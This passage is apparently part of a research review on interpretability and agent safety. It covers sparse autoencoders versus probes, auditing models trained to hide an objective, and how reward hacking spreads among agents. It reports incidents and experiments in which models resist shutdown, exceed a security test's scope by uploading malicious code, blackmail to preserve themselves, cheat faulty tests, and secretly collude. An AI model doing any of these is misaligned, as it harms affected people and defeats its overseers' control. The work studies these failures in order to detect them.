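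Instead, linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

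That evidence covers one concept in one model, while *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The paper focuses on conditions that make probing difficult: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

For each dataset, the researchers picked whichever method did best on a validation set and scored it on fresh data. They did this first with only the simpler methods available and then with SAE probes added. Counting the datasets on which SAEs won would have been misleading, because two equally good methods will each win about half the time by luck. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

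SAEs also looked useful for finding bad labels and misleading patterns in the datasets, until simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, so bias against SAEs is an unlikely explanation. However, the two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

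A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), examined why SAEs might perform poorly by testing them on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

An SAE can rebuild activations without finding the features behind them. Suppose, for example, that the true features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their strengths are never negative. A dictionary with the entries (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can rebuild every activation. It rebuilds (1, 0), for instance, by adding half of the first entry to half of the second. The dictionary explains all of the variance but contains neither feature. Real activations may suit SAEs better than the artificial ones did, but researchers can't check this directly because they don't know the true features.

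### Detecting and steering concepts

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Potts and colleagues compared methods for both detection and steering in *AxBench* (2025). They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and took 500 concepts from descriptions of the SAEs' own features. In the detection test, each method had to identify which texts contained a concept.

In the steering test, the model had to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

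score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the whole score is 0, so a method can't win by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. The average results were roughly as follows:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
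| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not applicable |

The word counter, which used nothing from inside the model, easily beat the SAE feature. This was partly because of the feature descriptions. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE's detection score rose to about 0.92. But subtracting two averages, which also requires labelled examples, did slightly better without an SAE.

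Later work improved steering with SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov chose features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them. This made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons can also steer about as well as trained methods.

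These results narrow the gap between SAEs and other internal methods, but not necessarily the gap between SAEs and prompting. Tripling the SAE's score in the table would raise it to only about 0.5. However, a user's later instructions may override a prompt.

Internal methods have a clearer advantage when the amount of computation matters. A probe adds almost none because it reads activations that the model has already computed, whereas having a second language model check every conversation adds a lot. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (János Kramár and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect misuse of Google's models. The early probes often failed on texts much longer than those they had trained on, so the researchers redesigned them. Combining probes with a language model that checks the uncertain cases gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation.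 The probes read many neurons together and don't explain how the model computes its answers.

### Searching for a hidden objective

To train a probe, someone must specify what to look for. Auditing experiments test a situation in which nobody outside the experiment knows what is wrong, which should suit methods that can discover things without labels.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but left out of the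 second stage, which suggests it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. SAE features could lead an investigator from an odd answer, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, to the idea of biases in reward models.

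But the experiment can't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because every team that had it could also read the training data. In further tests, an ordinary search of the data by meaning was a good alternative to the SAE. The SAE would be more valuable to an outside auditor without access to the training data. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the results.

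Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the test larger and easier to repeat. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

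Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, so a poor result may mean that the agent used the tool badly. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, and models better trained not to confess were harder to audit. A ranking of tools on planted behaviours may therefore not hold for behaviours that develop by accident in ordinary training.

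The SAE tools in these experiments work on learned features. Both experiments came before Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions, so neither could test whether an agent with a readable list of neurons would do better.

### Why two laboratories changed course

After the negative results of March 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained the team's wider move away from reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now uses whichever method works and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models that stand in for the goal of making advanced AI safe.

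Nanda and colleagues' main reason was that they had learned so little from their own work on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 on the method and measured their progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. The accuracy improved, but they say they didn't know how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent. They still consider SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody knew to look for, but prefer a purpose-built dataset when they already know what they are looking for.

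Their leading example of the new approach is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

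This is probably the best example so far of looking inside a model helping where a behavioural test had failed. The example depends on the vector mainly affecting the model's awareness of the test, because an intervention that disrupted the model more generally might also make it behave worse. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same strength would help rule this out.

Another DeepMind investigation succeeded without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first and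 using more complicated ones only if those fail.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction.

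One of Lindsey's reasons is that the simpler methods may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As models write down less of what they compute, reading their reasoning reveals less, so internal methods could start to outperform simpler ones in comparisons where they now do worse.

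The other main reason is that there are more and more incidents to explain. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Neither team claims to have shown that full decomposition is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say it might work with more time and investment, but they judged that their effort was better spent elsewhere. The Sonnet 4.5 result does count against the idea that a laboratory has to understand the parts before it can do anything useful, because it came from a single direction across many neurons, without an account of the circuit that produced it.

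### What internals added to one investigation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows what internal methods can add to a real case. In the most serious of its four incidents, a security exercise required Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's live database.

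In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. The investigators wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake, and most of their evidence came from methods that didn't involve looking inside the model. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, but in the original run the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

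The investigators also edited the transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real increased the share of runs in which the model said it was real, or at least considered it, from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

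Anthropic then applied two tools to the model's activations. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a paragraph of text that should let a second network rebuild the vector. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Both tools use whole activation vectors, so they are population methods.

The model explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real, although the model didn't mention that possibility in the surrounding reasoning. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" appeared in the T-lens output at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The activations may therefore have contained doubts that the model didn't write down.

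Interpreting the 19% also requires knowing how often the autoencoder gives the same signal when the environment really is simulated. Its output can include made-up details, and it might describe a payment page as real because the page looked realistic, even if the model held no such belief.

When investigators interrupted the run to ask about possible harm, the model often answered that everything was simulated. In 103 of 2,430 such answers (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as justifying a decision to continue. This may be a sign that the model was making excuses, but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoder may simply have described the text.

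A comparison from another incident partly addresses this. In 210 answers, an internal research model said it wouldn't attack real targets, then continued anyway. The autoencoder showed stable signs of rationalisation in ten of these, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right kind of comparison, but a signal that appears in only 5% of cases needs a large comparison group. In a group of 15 answers, for example, it would be absent by chance about 46% of the time.

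Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Like the other tests, the internal results indicate that the model's confidence was unjustified, and they suggest it may not have been genuine. They don't identify which neurons, features or circuits caused the attack, and Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training.

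The incident also shows why an independent source of evidence would be valuable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed this attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that read activations wouldn't depend on that text in the same way. But to be useful, it would have to give few false alarms on the many exercises that really are simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably without having to determine what the model believed.

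### Whether understanding pays late

Some researchers think comparisons with simpler methods are the wrong way to judge basic science. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin being limited to work that would be useful within ten years. Potts also defends deep theory, although he co-authored AxBench. He compares working without it to structural engineering without models of wind shear, and notes that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption.

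These examples show that understanding can become useful long after it is gained, but they are all successes. Someone deciding how much obscure research to fund would also need to know how often it never becomes useful.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that interpretability research has the extra work of producing an explanation, but has to compete with methods that don't try to explain anything. The work that continues is then whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The post's example is natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the tool may make up the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Anthropic's caution about its own results supports this criticism.

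Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it, though they disagree about how large that part should be. They think curiosity already draws more researchers to this work than its results justify, and that researchers easily persuade themselves they are making progress. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then making a deliberate decision about whether to continue. By the end, researchers should be able to show that their findings help with some measurable task, even if they chose the task afterwards. They report that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a finished result but not particularly helpful during the research.

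Their experience with SAEs is a good reason to use some kind of check, since months of improving scores had given them little evidence of whether the method worked. It doesn't settle which check to use. A comparison with probes is fair if the aim is to detect something people can already label, but it would undervalue a method meant to find things nobody has thought to label.

The check can also test understanding directly. Nanda and colleagues accept any prediction that could turn out false, as long as understanding the behaviour matters for the larger goal. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for closing lists to predict, correctly, that long inner lists would make the model leave out a bracket. A simpler method could have found the same failure by trying enough lists, so what remains to be compared is how many it would have needed.

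## Behaviour that arises over many steps or among many models

The circuit for closing lists explains how a model chooses one token. An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser. It may write many thousands of tokens before it finishes, and each requires another pass through the network. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings are still largely unknown. Google DeepMind's team has also said that current techniques struggle with long agentic behaviour. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system, since an agent's own text, its tools and other agents all affect what it does.

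### Text that feeds back

After each pass, the program that runs the model picks one token, usually at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The program also adds search results and messages from other agents to the text.

Suppose a model that books flights begins by writing either "I'll look for the cheapest flight" or "I'll look for the fastest flight", with equal probability. It books an overnight flight in 95% of runs after the first sentence and in 5% after the second. A researcher who traces an overnight booking from a "cheapest" run would correctly find that it depended on the word "cheapest". Tracing the forward pass that chose this word would show that "fastest" had been just as likely. Each explanation could be complete without showing that an early random choice largely determined the booking, which the researcher can see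 only by comparing whole runs.

The individual passes through the network determine how likely a run is to take each possible course. But a long run has far too many possible courses to list, so researchers have to sample them.

### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, study the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and use the sentence as their unit. To measure a sentence's importance, they do the following:

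1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original.
3. Cut the reasoning just after the original sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution:

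importance = Σ p(answer without the sentence) × ln( p(answer without) / p(answer with) )

If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard maths problems that it solved in 25–75% of attempts. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply.

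An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. It misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has chosen a better plan but has not yet done the calculation. Across the 20 solutions studied, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

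The researchers also found attention heads in the model that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the planning ones. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (rank correlation 0.22). Resampling shows which sentence changed the outcome, but not how the network used it. It also takes a lot of computation, because the solutions averaged 144 sentences and testing every sentence in a solution of that length could take 14,400 continuations.

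### Reasons that return and reasons left out

When researchers delete an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few sentences later. This makes the idea look unimportant, much as self-repair hides the importance of an attention head. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears, and count the attempts.

In one test, a model can protect itself by threatening to reveal a man's affair. In four models, sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had an effect of only 0.001–0.003. That is comparable to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changing from 50% to 53%. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

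This is good evidence that the stated wish to survive had little effect. It is weaker evidence about an unstated wish, because another of the group's experiments showed that information can guide reasoning without appearing in it. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As they included more of it, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually with a gradual increase. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider, so no single sentence explained the answer.

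### Which step of a run caused the outcome

The same approach works on runs in which a model uses tools. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision.

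Shah resamples one step at a time and reruns everything after it. Rerunning from an irrelevant early step also reruns the decisive step, which can then turn out differently and make the irrelevant step appear to matter. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome. So far, the evidence comes from artificial cases and simulated tools.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reuses the original random draws in the later steps instead of drawing new ones. In an artificial four-step run, ordinary resampling gave an irrelevant step and the decisive one the same effect, −0.5. With the draws fixed, the irrelevant step correctly scored 0 and the decisive one still scored −0.5. But a score of 0 doesn't prove that a step had no effect. On about one run in ten, the decisive step also scored exactly 0, because its direct effect cancelled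 its effect through a later step.

Predicting an agent's success or failure is easier than finding its cause. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict this from the agent's actions and the responses of its tools. After training on a handful of labelled runs of the same task, they scored up to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers used no activations, so a probe meant to predict agents' failures should have to beat them.

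### How cheating spreads between agents

Experiments on groups of agents can also find causes without examining a model's internals. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The 17 preregistered experiments involved six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report if the task was impossible.

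When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. To find the cause, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the accompanying notes in the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated.

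Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, with no labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

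Those two figures are weaker causal evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid didn't randomly assign which agents had a cheating neighbour after the first round. The planted cheater also can't directly account for the initial 11%, because its six neighbours were at most 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose. Something like frustration with the test may have contributed, since seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. The task mattered too, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

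The label experiments show how much the wording of the record changes behaviour, but not what happens inside the model. An agent might treat acceptance as permission, or it might copy the only code it has seen pass. Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 1 means explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. This suggests that the agent treats acceptance as permission, but the margins of error overlap and the model is much smaller than those in the main experiments.

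### Reading several models at once

Little work combines activations from several agents, and the main examples try to detect secret collusion. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, had four agents discuss a decision and vote, after privately telling some of them to steer the result. A probe trained on colluding and honest agents gives each agent a score. One way to combine the scores is

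split = (average of the two highest scores) − (average of the two lowest)

Scores of 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 give a split of 2.5, which suggests two colluders. This method still measures each agent separately and then compares them. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are, so it comes closer to describing the group.

The researchers tested these methods on blackjack games in which one agent secretly signalled the card count to another through table talk. The best method for each of four models scored 0.99 to 1.00. On other new tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate. Three of five methods did no better than guessing when agents approved each other's faulty work without being told to collude.

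Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that collusion probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the published method scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing. A probe trained with refusers as examples of honest agents separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text and reran the model.

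They then trained a probe on agents that all had the same instruction and could choose whether to join. It still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, even the best version caught only 45% of attempts. These probes also need access to every agent's activations, which an outsider doesn't have when the agents run on closed commercial models.

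### Whether groups need methods of their own

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation does not detect misbehaviour that spreads between agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson similarly concludes that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to a group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated one of these incidents, in which OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned message board and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Examining one agent's weights would not reveal what other agents had posted on the board. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes how agents can also save ideas in files that survive when the agents' contexts are reset.

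Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, propose treating agents the way biologists treat cells in an organism, as complicated units whose interactions one can study without describing each unit's internals. They argue that groups of agents are unusually easy to inspect because the agents communicate in ordinary language. Reading their messages is less helpful when agents hide their aims. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote.

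The opposing view is that group behaviour reduces to each model's response to its context. An agent has the same weights alone and in a team, and its teammates can affect it only through what it reads. Vaid's results partly support this. Lone agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so cheating did not require a teammate. Behaviour also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

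Predicting what a group of agents will do requires knowing both how each agent responds and who sees whose work. If each agent with a cheating neighbour has a 44% chance of cheating, a cheater with six honest neighbours produces an average of about 2.6 new cheaters in the next round, and cheating spreads. If only one agent sees each cheater's work, the same 44% chance produces an average of 0.44 new cheaters, and the chain usually dies out. Researchers could test how well these two factors explain group behaviour by measuring agents' responses one at a time, using them to simulate a network, and comparing the simulation with a live one.
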